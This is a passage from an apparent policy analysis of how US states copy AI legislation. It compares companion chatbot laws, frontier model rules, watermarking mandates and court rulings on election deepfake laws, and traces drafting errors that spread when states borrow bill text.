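Other critics fear that small companies will end up under rules written for large ones. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing costly regulation on the whole country. As written, the frontier laws require little of a startup. A developer below the computing threshold has no duties under them. One above it with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents and publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The penalty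 clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would not face the standard fine.

Small companies could still face costs through their contracts. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* advises employers to ask their AI vendors whether they comply with SB 53, and vendors that build on a frontier model may have to get the answers from the model's developer. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

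Illinois's wording gives startups a more specific reason for concern. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Illinois shortened this to anyone who "trains" a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, and it counts the computing power used in the original training run. A startup that fine-tunes another company's large open model might use a tiny fraction of that amount. Without the revenue, it could not be a "large" developer in Illinois, but it would be less sure than in California that it fell outside the definition of a frontier developer.

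## Tracing the chatbot safety bills

Only three states have passed frontier laws, but twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists states with legislatures of every size. Idaho and Rhode Island are in the National Conference of State Legislatures' most part-time group, and Nebraska's single chamber has 49 members. This range makes the chatbot laws the best available test of whether legislatures with few staff copy more AI bill text than others.

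### What prompted the bills

Many of the bills respond to suicides and self-harm among young people who had confided in chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted thirteen lawsuits over chatbots filed by March 2026, most of them by parents. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that grieving parents also told their stories to lawmakers across the country. Plaintiffs and government investigators objected to features that foster emotional dependence and to the lack of age checks and parental controls, and many bills address the same concerns. Shared events like these can explain why so many states acted at around the same time, but not why their laws share wording.

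*Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) counted more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states early in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later listed about 126 bills in 37 states. The forum's figures for 2025 imply only about eight, though it may have classified bills differently that year. When the 2026 count stood at 98, Democrats had introduced 53 percent of the bills and Republicans 46 percent, a more even split than for AI bills in general.

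An earlier edition of the tracker, by Gluck and Fryc, lists 16 enacted chatbot laws, 11 of them from 2026. New York's governor has since signed another. *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, reports that California has also enacted further rules on children's companion chatbots, which brings the 2026 total to at least 13.

### Two early laws and the phrases they supplied

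New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion by behaviors such as remembering a user between sessions or starting emotional conversations. Operators must remind all users every three hours that the companion is not human, and must have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The law has no extra rules for minors, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, was the first to add protections for young users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reported that lobbyists fought over SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, partly because some hoped the result would become a national model. Newsom vetoed AB 1064.

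The scope of SB 243 had already narrowed by then. An early version excluded only customer service bots, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, while the final text also excludes business tools, some video game characters and some voice assistants. A pediatricians' association and several online safety groups withdrew their support. Sacha Haworth, a critic of the bill, told Governing magazine that legislators had accepted "industry-led changes" but not her group's edits.

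Four pieces of wording from these two states recur in later laws:

- **The three-hour reminder.** Eleven of the twelve companion laws use a three-hour interval for at least some users. Hawaii's is the exception, with hourly notices for minors. Drafters working separately would be unlikely to settle on the same number.
- **"Crisis service providers".** An early version of SB 243 used this phrase for the hotlines to which a chatbot must refer users, according to a California Senate analysis. New York's law uses it too and adds "or other appropriate crisis services". Nebraska and Idaho have the longer version, so their protocol clause probably came from New York.
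- **The misled user.** California requires a notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that the chatbot is human. Nebraska and Idaho use the same words.
- **Rewards "at unpredictable intervals".** SB 243 originally restricted these rewards, which work like a slot machine's payouts, but legislators deleted the clause. It reappears in Nebraska and Idaho, where it protects only minors and applies only if the operator intends to increase engagement.

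### Nebraska and Idaho: the same text, edited in the same way

*Six states, one playbook*, published by the AI news site Transformer in March 2026, identified strikingly similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, and compared them to a bill that Oregon had just passed. But the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) had its first reading on January 21, so it cannot have been a copy of Oregon's finished law. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and the other five became law in some form.

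The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) matches Nebraska's bill almost clause for clause. Both have the same definition of a covered service, the same test for when an operator knows that a user is a minor and the same five duties toward minors in the same order. Idaho's bill defines "visual depiction", but its ban on such depictions of sexual conduct uses California's phrase, "visual material". Nebraska's bill uses the term it defines. This small difference suggests that Idaho did not simply copy Nebraska and that the two states were probably working from different versions of a common draft.

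They then made three of the same changes:

- They removed "develops and" from the definition of an operator, so a company that offers somebody else's finished chatbot to the public is now clearly covered.
- They excluded customer service chatbots.
- They reworded the clause that protects model developers from liability so that it refers to a "third-party operator".

Idaho had amended its bill by March 18, when Nebraska's was still in committee. Nebraska may have taken its edits from Idaho, or one adviser may have suggested them to both states.

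Google is the company most often linked to these bills. It supported them in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes at a Hawaii hearing. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. The evidence linking Google to these bills is weaker than the confidential draft that linked Workday to the hiring bills, because a company can ask several states for the same clause without having written the bill.

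The way each state enacted its bill made the text hard to check. Nebraska's legislators inserted LB 1185 into a bill on farm data, as LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026) records, and changed the attorney general's duty from "shall enforce" to "may enforce". The Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* (2026), the sponsors' summary of that state's bill, described a mandatory "persistent disclaimer" for minors. The bill is less strict than the summary suggests, because operators can instead show a notice at the start of each session and every three hours.

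### What a change in the definition adds or removes

The definition in the California Legislature's *CA SB243* covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, "including by" showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This wording may reach further than its sponsors meant. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants.

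Judging by the text quoted in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*, Connecticut kept most of California's definition but dropped the words about social needs. A company therefore cannot avoid Connecticut's law by arguing that its assistant is for work and does not meet anyone's social needs. The law covers any assistant that responds like a person and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, unless an exception applies. Tobey and colleagues group Connecticut with the states that cover any bot that simulates conversation, but the quoted definition also requires the ability to sustain a relationship.

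The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) also drops the relationship test. Its definition looks like the broadest of the three, covering any publicly available program that "primarily simulates human conversation", but its seven exclusions remove many products, including any chatbot that is a feature of another application.

| Product | California | Connecticut | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
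| Companion app that remembers its users | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant that remembers its users | Depends on whether it can meet social needs | Probably covered | Covered |
| General assistant that forgets each conversation | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Companion character inside a social media app | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Smart speaker that acts as a friend and remembers past talks | Covered | Depends on the exception for stand-alone devices | Excluded |
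| Maths tutor | Probably not covered | Probably excluded | Excluded |

The exclusion in the fourth row matters most for safety. If a teenager talked to the same character in a stand-alone app and inside a social network, Nebraska's rules would apply only to the stand-alone app. Transformer noted that this exclusion could exempt Meta's and Google's popular chatbots. Georgia's bill was the only one of the six without it.

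An exclusion can become broader when another state borrows it, as happened with smart speakers. California excludes a voice assistant only if it does not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. Nebraska and Idaho kept the phrase "speaker and voice command interface" but left out both conditions.

The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026) added one of California's more careful limits. It exempts a video game chatbot only if the chatbot stays on the subject of the game and does not discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm. But the bill already exempted chatbots that are features of other software, which includes games. A game character that discusses suicide would fail the new test but could still be exempt under the older exclusion, unless a court decided that the specific rule overrides the general one.

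Hawaii moved furthest from the shared text. Its bill still excluded embedded chatbots in March, but Tobey and colleagues found that the final law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses. Hawaii has one of the ten most full-time legislatures, which fits the idea that well-staffed legislatures rewrite more. An organised youth group, the Young People's Alliance, also pressed for an alternative bill there.

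### Notices, crisis protocols and limits for minors

The table compares three clauses in seven laws. New York's 2026 law adds to its 2025 law and does not replace it.

| Law | Notice that the chatbot is a machine | Protocol for self-harm | Limits for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Everyone, every three hours | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | None |
| California, 2025 | Anyone who might be misled; known minors every three hours | Same, and published online | Measures against sexual images and suggestions |
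| Nebraska, 2026 | Anyone who might be misled; minors constantly, or each session and every three hours | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence; no unpredictable rewards |
| Idaho, 2026 | Same as Nebraska | Suicidal thoughts only | Nearly the same as Nebraska |
| Rhode Island, 2026 | Everyone, every three hours | Required | None |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Everyone every three hours; minors hourly | Self-harm and violence | No access to chatbots foreseeably capable of listed harms |
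| New York, 2026 | No chatbots that pretend to be human to minors | 2025 rule still applies | Ban on 12 categories of unsafe features; age checks |

Rhode Island has the same combination of duties as New York's 2025 law, so that law is its likely source. Idaho dropped the words "or self-harm" from its protocol clause. Unlike Nebraska, it therefore does not require an operator's protocol to cover a user who describes cutting herself but does not mention suicide.

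The protocol also became weaker between California and Nebraska. In California, an operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol, and must publish the details. Nebraska requires operators to adopt one but not to publish it, so parents and researchers can't easily check what it contains. Oregon made the protocol stronger by requiring operators to intervene further, using "clinical best practices", if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number.

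Connecticut's limits for minors depend on what a chatbot could foreseeably do. Suppose a company's filter blocks 999 out of 1,000 sexual replies to children. The company complies in Nebraska if the filter is a reasonable measure, but in Connecticut it may not offer the chatbot to minors if the remaining failures are reasonably foreseeable, and its own test results would probably show that they are. The Wiley analysis of the Connecticut law describes a way for operators to avoid this restriction if their safeguards meet or exceed industry standards, so the rule may end up only as strict as common practice.

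The Connecticut clause closely resembles wording in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. As with the incident-reporting phrase from SB 1047, another state appears to have adopted wording that California never enacted.

Protections for minors also depend on how an operator learns a user's age. In Nebraska and Idaho, they apply when the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and most cover only account holders, so a 14-year-old who uses a chatbot without signing in gets little protection. Colorado and Georgia require operators to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia's requirement depends on the risk of sexual content.

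New York's new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires several methods of checking age, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. At least one must work without government identification, and providers must delete the age data afterwards. The banned features include chatbots that discourage children from seeking help from trusted adults, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

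New York and California, with two of the country's best-staffed legislatures, returned to the subject within about a year and passed stricter rules. Idaho and Rhode Island stayed close to texts that others had supplied. This matches the earlier finding that thinly staffed legislatures copy more of the simple policies. However, Utah, New Hampshire and Maine, all with part-time legislatures, passed their own chatbot laws in 2025, before there was much to copy. Party control does not explain the pattern neatly either, because Rhode Island is Democratic and Republican-led Georgia passed some of the stricter rules.

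### Who may sue

California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Oregon also allows private suits, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists Washington's bill among those that do.

Nebraska and Idaho use the same $1,000 figure, but as a civil penalty per violation that only the attorney general can seek, capped at $500,000 per operator. Nebraska's attorney general can also recover damages on behalf of an injured person. Idaho's act cannot even "support a private right of action under any other law". A family there could still sue for negligence but could not base its claim on the company's violation of the chatbot law.

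Critics of leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone worry about resources. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that many attorneys general lack the staff and often have to ask for money. The sponsors of Idaho's law estimated that it would cost the state nothing, so they planned no new spending on enforcement.

### The contest over the model

CCIA, the technology trade group, wants other states to copy Nebraska. Its article, *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, makes three main arguments for the state's law:

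- Companies can quickly tell whether the law covers them, because it lists its exclusions.
- It regulates specific features, such as adult-minor romantic role-play, instead of making companies predict undefined harms. That also reduces the risk of a free-speech challenge.
- Enforcement by the attorney general alone prevents "spurious litigation", and the developer of a model is not liable for what another company builds with it.

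The second argument is the strongest. An operator can test for romantic role-play with a child more easily than it can prove that it took reasonable care. But Nebraska's law limits what a chatbot may say about being human and requires recurring notices, which the Future of Privacy Forum identifies as a possible source of First Amendment challenges. The claim of clarity is less convincing. It is unclear whether a chatbot that only gives dating advice is limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", and the CCIA article's list of exceptions leaves out the one for chatbots inside other applications.

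The Transparency Coalition offers a chatbot template alongside its other model bills. Jaisimha objects to relying on attorneys general. He also objects to the test for whether a company knows a user is a minor, which he calls a "technical loophole". Bagchi responds that companies cannot verify age without invading privacy, and that Hawaii's version of the test could push them to collect more data about everyone. New York's deletion rule reduces that risk, but users still have to hand over the data first.

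A third template is based on product liability. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, which more than 70 organisations endorse, would make companies liable for harm their chatbots cause, as they would be for a phone charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open. This would give companies a reason to fix dangers that legislators did not anticipate, but it would also create the open-ended liability that CCIA wants to avoid.

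Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbot protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

CCIA published its recommendation in August 2026, after most legislatures had adjourned, so it cannot explain why Nebraska's and Idaho's laws already share text. The 2027 sessions will be the first in which sponsors can choose between Nebraska's law and the stricter ones from Connecticut, New York and California as a model. Most of the 2026 companion laws will not yet have been in force for a full session. Nebraska's and Idaho's do not take effect until July 1, 2027, so sponsors who copy either one in the spring will have no evidence of how it works.

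## Whether copied bills carry errors: legal and technical reviews

A sponsor who copies Nebraska's or Idaho's chatbot law in 2027 will copy its mistakes too. Flaws in state bills fall into four groups:

- drafting errors, such as a wrong citation or a term that the bill never defines
- poor fit, when a clause works alongside one state's law but not another's
- unworkable duties, which require something the technology cannot do
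- legal invalidity, when a clause violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law

Two bills can have the same flaw even if neither state copied it from the other, because legislators who misunderstand a technology in the same way can independently write the same duty that is impossible to meet. A flaw is copied only if the later state took text that already contained it.

### Wrong citations and missing definitions

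The clearest example of a copied error comes from health insurance. In 2014 Missouri's legislature passed SB 508, a bill on background checks for "navigators", who help people enrol through the federal insurance website. The bill required applicants to submit fingerprints in compliance with "Public Law 92-554". That law deals with alcohol abuse, according to *Missouri governor vetoes health navigator limits* (Lieb, 2014). The law on federal criminal records is Public Law 92-544.

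ALEC's template contained the same wrong number. ALEC had adopted the template as official policy in January 2014, according to Brendan Fischer of PR Watch, an advocacy group's website. Governor Jay Nixon, a Democrat, vetoed the bill that July and blamed legislators for "copying and pasting" from ALEC. He may have had other reasons too, since a federal judge had blocked an earlier Missouri law on navigators that January.

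Other states avoided the mistake. Arizona's version had the right number, and Louisiana's cited no specific federal law. A legislature can therefore pass a similar policy without the template's error if someone checks the citation.

AI bills contain similar errors, such as the wrong ISO/IEC standard number that Ohio's HB 392 shares with Montana's computing act. Ohio's error probably matters less than Missouri's, because the bill also accepted other recognised standards. The undefined term "large frontier model", which Illinois shares with New York, is probably harmless too, since a court could work out its meaning from the surrounding definitions.

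### Clauses that did not fit together

Indiana's religious freedom law of 2015 had a more serious problem. Jansa and colleagues describe two provisions that it borrowed. One, which South Carolina had passed earlier, treated corporations as people. The other, which Texas had passed, let people use religious freedom as a defence in cases that did not involve the government. Together, the provisions gave businesses leeway to discriminate legally against LGBT people. Indiana's legislators soon amended the law to clarify it.

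Under the two-part test, Indiana copied the text but created the flaw itself by combining the provisions. A reviewer who compared each clause with its source would have found a faithful copy and might have missed the problem. Some supporters may have wanted the result, but the quick amendment suggests that many legislators had not expected it.

Indiana adapted another borrowed law more carefully. Jansa and colleagues found some evidence that Indiana started from Texas's text when writing its safe haven law, which lets parents give up a newborn without being prosecuted. The state loosened the rule on the infant's age and added language to protect the identity of the person leaving the child.

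AI bills carry the same risk when they combine clauses from different families of bills. Montana's computing act, for example, uses the term "consequential decision" from the high-risk bills but omits their definition, so it is unclear what its infrastructure duty covers.

### Circular definitions

A long bill may define dozens of terms, many of which depend on one another. Pham and colleagues, from the ACLU and Brown University, check these definitions by drawing them as a graph. Each term is a point, with an arrow to each term used in its definition. Software can then look for circular definitions, where following the arrows leads back to the starting term.

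Their main example is the AI Civil Rights Act, the 2024 federal bill based on the Lawyers' Committee's template. It contains this circle:

process → personal data → de-identified data → process

The bill defines "process" as performing operations on personal data, such as storing or analysing it. Personal data excludes de-identified data, and the definition of de-identified data relies on "process", so the definitions are circular.

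Pham and colleagues remove the circularity by deleting the reference to personal data from the definition of "process". The chain of definitions then ends at "process", which means storing, analysing or otherwise handling data of any kind. The bill can specify personal data wherever it regulates processing. The circularity was fairly harmless because people can recognise storing and analysing without first deciding whether the data is personal. If the Lawyers' Committee's template has the same circularity, state bills that copy its definitions will have it too.

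The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on credit reports and background checks, has a more damaging circle. A "consumer report" must come from a "consumer reporting agency", and an agency is a company that gathers information in order to supply consumer reports. Suppose a data broker sells files on people's finances. There are two consistent readings:

- The broker is an agency, so its files are consumer reports, and supplying them makes it an agency.
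- The broker is not an agency, so its files are not consumer reports, and it supplies nothing that would make it one.

The second reading exempts the broker from the law's duties. Data brokers have used these definitions to argue that some of the requirements do not apply to them, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has acknowledged the circularity. A circular definition creates a loophole when a company can choose the reading that exempts it and nothing outside the definition rules that reading out. Software can detect circular definitions, but a person has to judge whether each one matters.

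The graph also shows which definitions need extra care when a state borrows them. The American Privacy Rights Act, another federal bill from 2024, defines 60 terms, and 36 of the definitions refer to "individual", meaning a person who lives in the United States. A state that copied the bill would probably limit "individual" to its own residents, and that edit would affect all 36. The definition of "sensitive covered data" refers to 18 other terms, so a state that copied it alone would leave much of it unexplained.

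### Watermarking duties that technology cannot fully meet

Lawyers can find a wrong citation or a circular definition, but it takes technical knowledge to see that a duty is impossible to meet. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 legislative texts on content transparency, meaning ways of labelling or tracing AI-generated material. Thirty-two came from 18 states, ten from Congress and one from the European Union. The collection ends in early January 2025 and includes only seven enacted laws, six of them from US states.

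Two researchers coded the documents and developed a taxonomy of six questions. Some texts count under more than one answer.

| Question | Answers in the 43 texts |
|---|---|
| What content is covered? | Any use of AI (17); only some uses, such as substantial changes (23); not defined (3) |
| In what settings? | All (20); specific ones, most often election messages (23) |
| Who must do what? | Users disclose AI content (26); companies that provide models mark it (14); nobody may remove a mark (7); agencies develop standards (10) |
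| Which methods are acceptable? | Most texts describe them only broadly |
| What must a disclosure be like? | General qualities, such as being hard to remove (26); specific details, such as font size (25) |
| What is the penalty? | None mentioned (22); a fine (13); the same as under an existing law (8) |

A bill that covers any use of AI, as in the first row, could require a label on a photograph because the phone adjusted its brightness, or on an essay because software corrected the spelling.

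#### Marking every output

All 14 texts that put the duty on model providers set broad requirements for model outputs, which can be impossible to meet if read literally. An invisible text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, so it only works when the model has more than one acceptable choice. A request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one correct answer, which leaves no room for a watermark. Even a request for a single vowel has only five, which can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

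Some bills also specify what the mark must contain. California's SB 942, which became law in 2024, requires hidden disclosures to include details such as the date and time of creation. Identifying one of the 525,600 minutes in a year takes about 19 bits (log₂ 525,600). Fábrega and colleagues say invisible watermarks in text typically hold only a few bits. Metadata attached to a file can hold more, but a bill that required an invisible watermark in text to include the same details could not be met with current methods.

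#### Permanence, detection and removal

Ten texts require a mark to withstand attempts to remove it. An Illinois bill, for example, required disclosures to be "permanent or unable to be easily removed". But a watermark that survives one kind of editing, such as cropping, may not survive another, such as compression. The strongest visible watermark would cover the whole image and make it useless. Six texts require only what is "technically feasible", which is more realistic but doesn't specify which kinds of editing the mark must survive.

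Only two of the 14 texts requiring hidden marks mention how anyone would detect them. Under a literal reading of the other 12, a company could comply by using a watermark that nobody can detect.

Seven texts prohibit removing a watermark, which ordinary image compression can do by accident. Only one of them, an Ohio bill, limited the ban to people trying to conceal that AI had made the content. The other six could also make it illegal for researchers to test how easily a watermark can be removed.

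A company has to choose a marking method before a court rules, and "hard to remove" gives it little guidance. Courts might still read these duties sensibly, and Fábrega and colleagues think a judge is unlikely to demand the strongest possible mark at the expense of everything else.

The study shows that the flaws are common but does not trace their origins. New York and Mississippi bills both cover content "generated in whole or in part with the use of artificial intelligence", so they may share a source. Drafters could easily have made the more technical mistakes independently. A Pennsylvania bill defines a watermark as a mark on an image, simulation or video, although the bill also covers AI-generated text. There is no evidence that its drafters copied this mismatch.

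### Election deepfake laws in court

Election deepfake laws are the best legal test of shared AI clauses because several have already reached federal court. Public Citizen and other groups have supplied templates for them. Most of the laws prohibit distributing a realistic fake of a candidate near an election if it is meant to deceive voters or likely to damage the candidate. Many require a disclaimer or allow such fakes if they carry one.

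The period each law covers varies. California's AB 2839 applied from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Minnesota's law covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the voting period before an election, according to FindLaw. Montana's covers the last 60 days before an election, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026).

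#### The rulings against California

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice and labelled it a parody. California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video. On September 17 he signed two deepfake laws, and Kohls sued the same day.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked AB 2839 that October and struck it down in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he found that the law regulated speech based on its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, a test that requires a compelling reason for a law and the least restrictive way of acting on it. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason but ruled that California could have restricted less speech. He also found the law too vague.

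The table lists his main objections and compares AB 2839 with laws in Hawaii and Montana. It draws partly on the summary in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

| Feature of AB 2839 | The judge's objection | Hawaii and Montana |
|---|---|---|
| Covers fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | Allows fakes that help a candidate, so it discriminates by viewpoint | Hawaii covers media that may harm a candidate |
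| Harm need only be "reasonably likely" | Goes beyond defamation and fraud | Hawaii requires only disregard of a risk of harm |
| Sets lighter rules for candidates, broadcasters and websites | Discriminates between speakers | A judge found the same fault in Hawaii's law |
| Requires a disclaimer on satire | Compels speech and would "kill the joke" | Both laws use disclaimers |
| Lets anyone who receives the content sue | Extends far beyond people who suffered harm | Montana allows civil penalties and prosecution |

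AB 2839 already applied only to people who acted knowingly and with malice, and only around elections. Similar limits would probably not be enough to protect a copy that kept the bill's other features.

California's second law, AB 2655, failed for a different reason. It would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Any state that copied the removal duty would face the same conflict, no matter how carefully it defined a deepfake.

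California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Kohls's lawyers describe their latest brief as a defence of the ruling on AB 2655, so the appeal may not decide whether AB 2839's clauses were valid.

#### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's 2024 law used some of the same language as California's law from the same year. It banned recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects", as quoted in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The shared phrases suggest a common source but do not show that either state copied the other.

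Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 because it discriminated based on content and speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026). The plaintiffs included the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also challenged California's laws. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Clay Calvert (2026) called Hawaii's law an "overly broad" response.

In Montana, former state senator Dan Bartel sent out campaign material showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons. His lawyers argued that the pictures were not deepfakes. Jordan Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September 2026 for a political committee accused of breaking the election deepfake law.

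The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls, also represented Bartel and the committee. Its *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* cites the institute's California victory and makes similar objections to Montana's law, including viewpoint discrimination, compelled disclaimers and vague standards. Shared clauses can make laws easier to challenge as well as easier to write, because lawyers can reuse their arguments.

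#### Minnesota's law survives for now

Minnesota's election deepfake law is still in force, mainly because courts have ruled on who may challenge it and when. Kohls and state representative Mary Franson sued in September 2024. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit accepted that Franson could bring the case but refused to block the law because she had waited 16 months to sue, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026).

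Elon Musk's company X Corp. brought a separate case. The judge paused its constitutional claims during the Kohls appeal but let its Section 230 claim continue, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she ruled that X could not bring that claim either. Minnesota's deepfake law applies to people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it ever shared deepfakes for that purpose, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported.

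X has since amended its case. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. None of these rulings establishes that the law is constitutional, so another state would be unwise to assume that Minnesota's text is legally sound.

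#### What the rulings mean for other states

Three federal district judges have ruled against election deepfake laws, in California, Hawaii and Montana. All three judges follow the precedents of the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Their decisions do not bind judges in other states, and courts outside the circuit could disagree. Similar clauses are vulnerable wherever they came from, because judges examine what a law restricts.

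The rulings put some deepfake laws at more risk than others. Minnesota also bans AI "nudification", the use of AI to create fake nude images of real people. A federal judge has twice refused to block that law at the request of Musk's AI company xAI, most recently on September 4, 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). A guest on MPR News (2026) had predicted that such a law would be easier to defend than California's, which restricted political speech. The September decision lets Minnesota enforce the ban while the case continues.

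### When copying prevents errors

Writing a bill from scratch also produces mistakes, as the Pennsylvania watermark definition suggests. If ten states use one text, a reviewer who finds a flaw can warn all ten sponsors at once, whereas ten separate texts would each need checking. A later state can also copy a corrected version. A state that had copied Arizona's law on insurance navigators instead of ALEC's template would have got the right citation.

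Amendments to AI bills have also spread by copying. Connecticut's 2025 high-risk bill, for example, adopted Colorado's changes. Those changes came from negotiation rather than experience with the law, because no company had yet had to comply with Colorado's act. Repeated copying can make a clause look tested even though nobody has used it.

A bill can leave the details of technical duties to a standards body, as ten of the texts in the watermarking study do at least in part. The body can then update the standard when a better watermark becomes available, without each legislature having to amend its law. This works only if the law refers to the right standard, which Montana's and Ohio's texts did not, and the body knows which kinds of editing a watermark needs to survive.

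A state that has enacted a flawed clause keeps it until its legislators amend it or a court intervenes, even if other states have corrected theirs. Legislatures with few staff, which copy more of the simple policies, may also have the least time to follow lawsuits elsewhere. Montana passed its election deepfake law in 2025, after Judge Mendez had found that California's was probably unconstitutional. Louisiana's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2024, citing First Amendment concerns and the need for more study. Vermont's legislature had better warning, since its file on its own bill, S.23, includes the full California ruling, dated January 2026.
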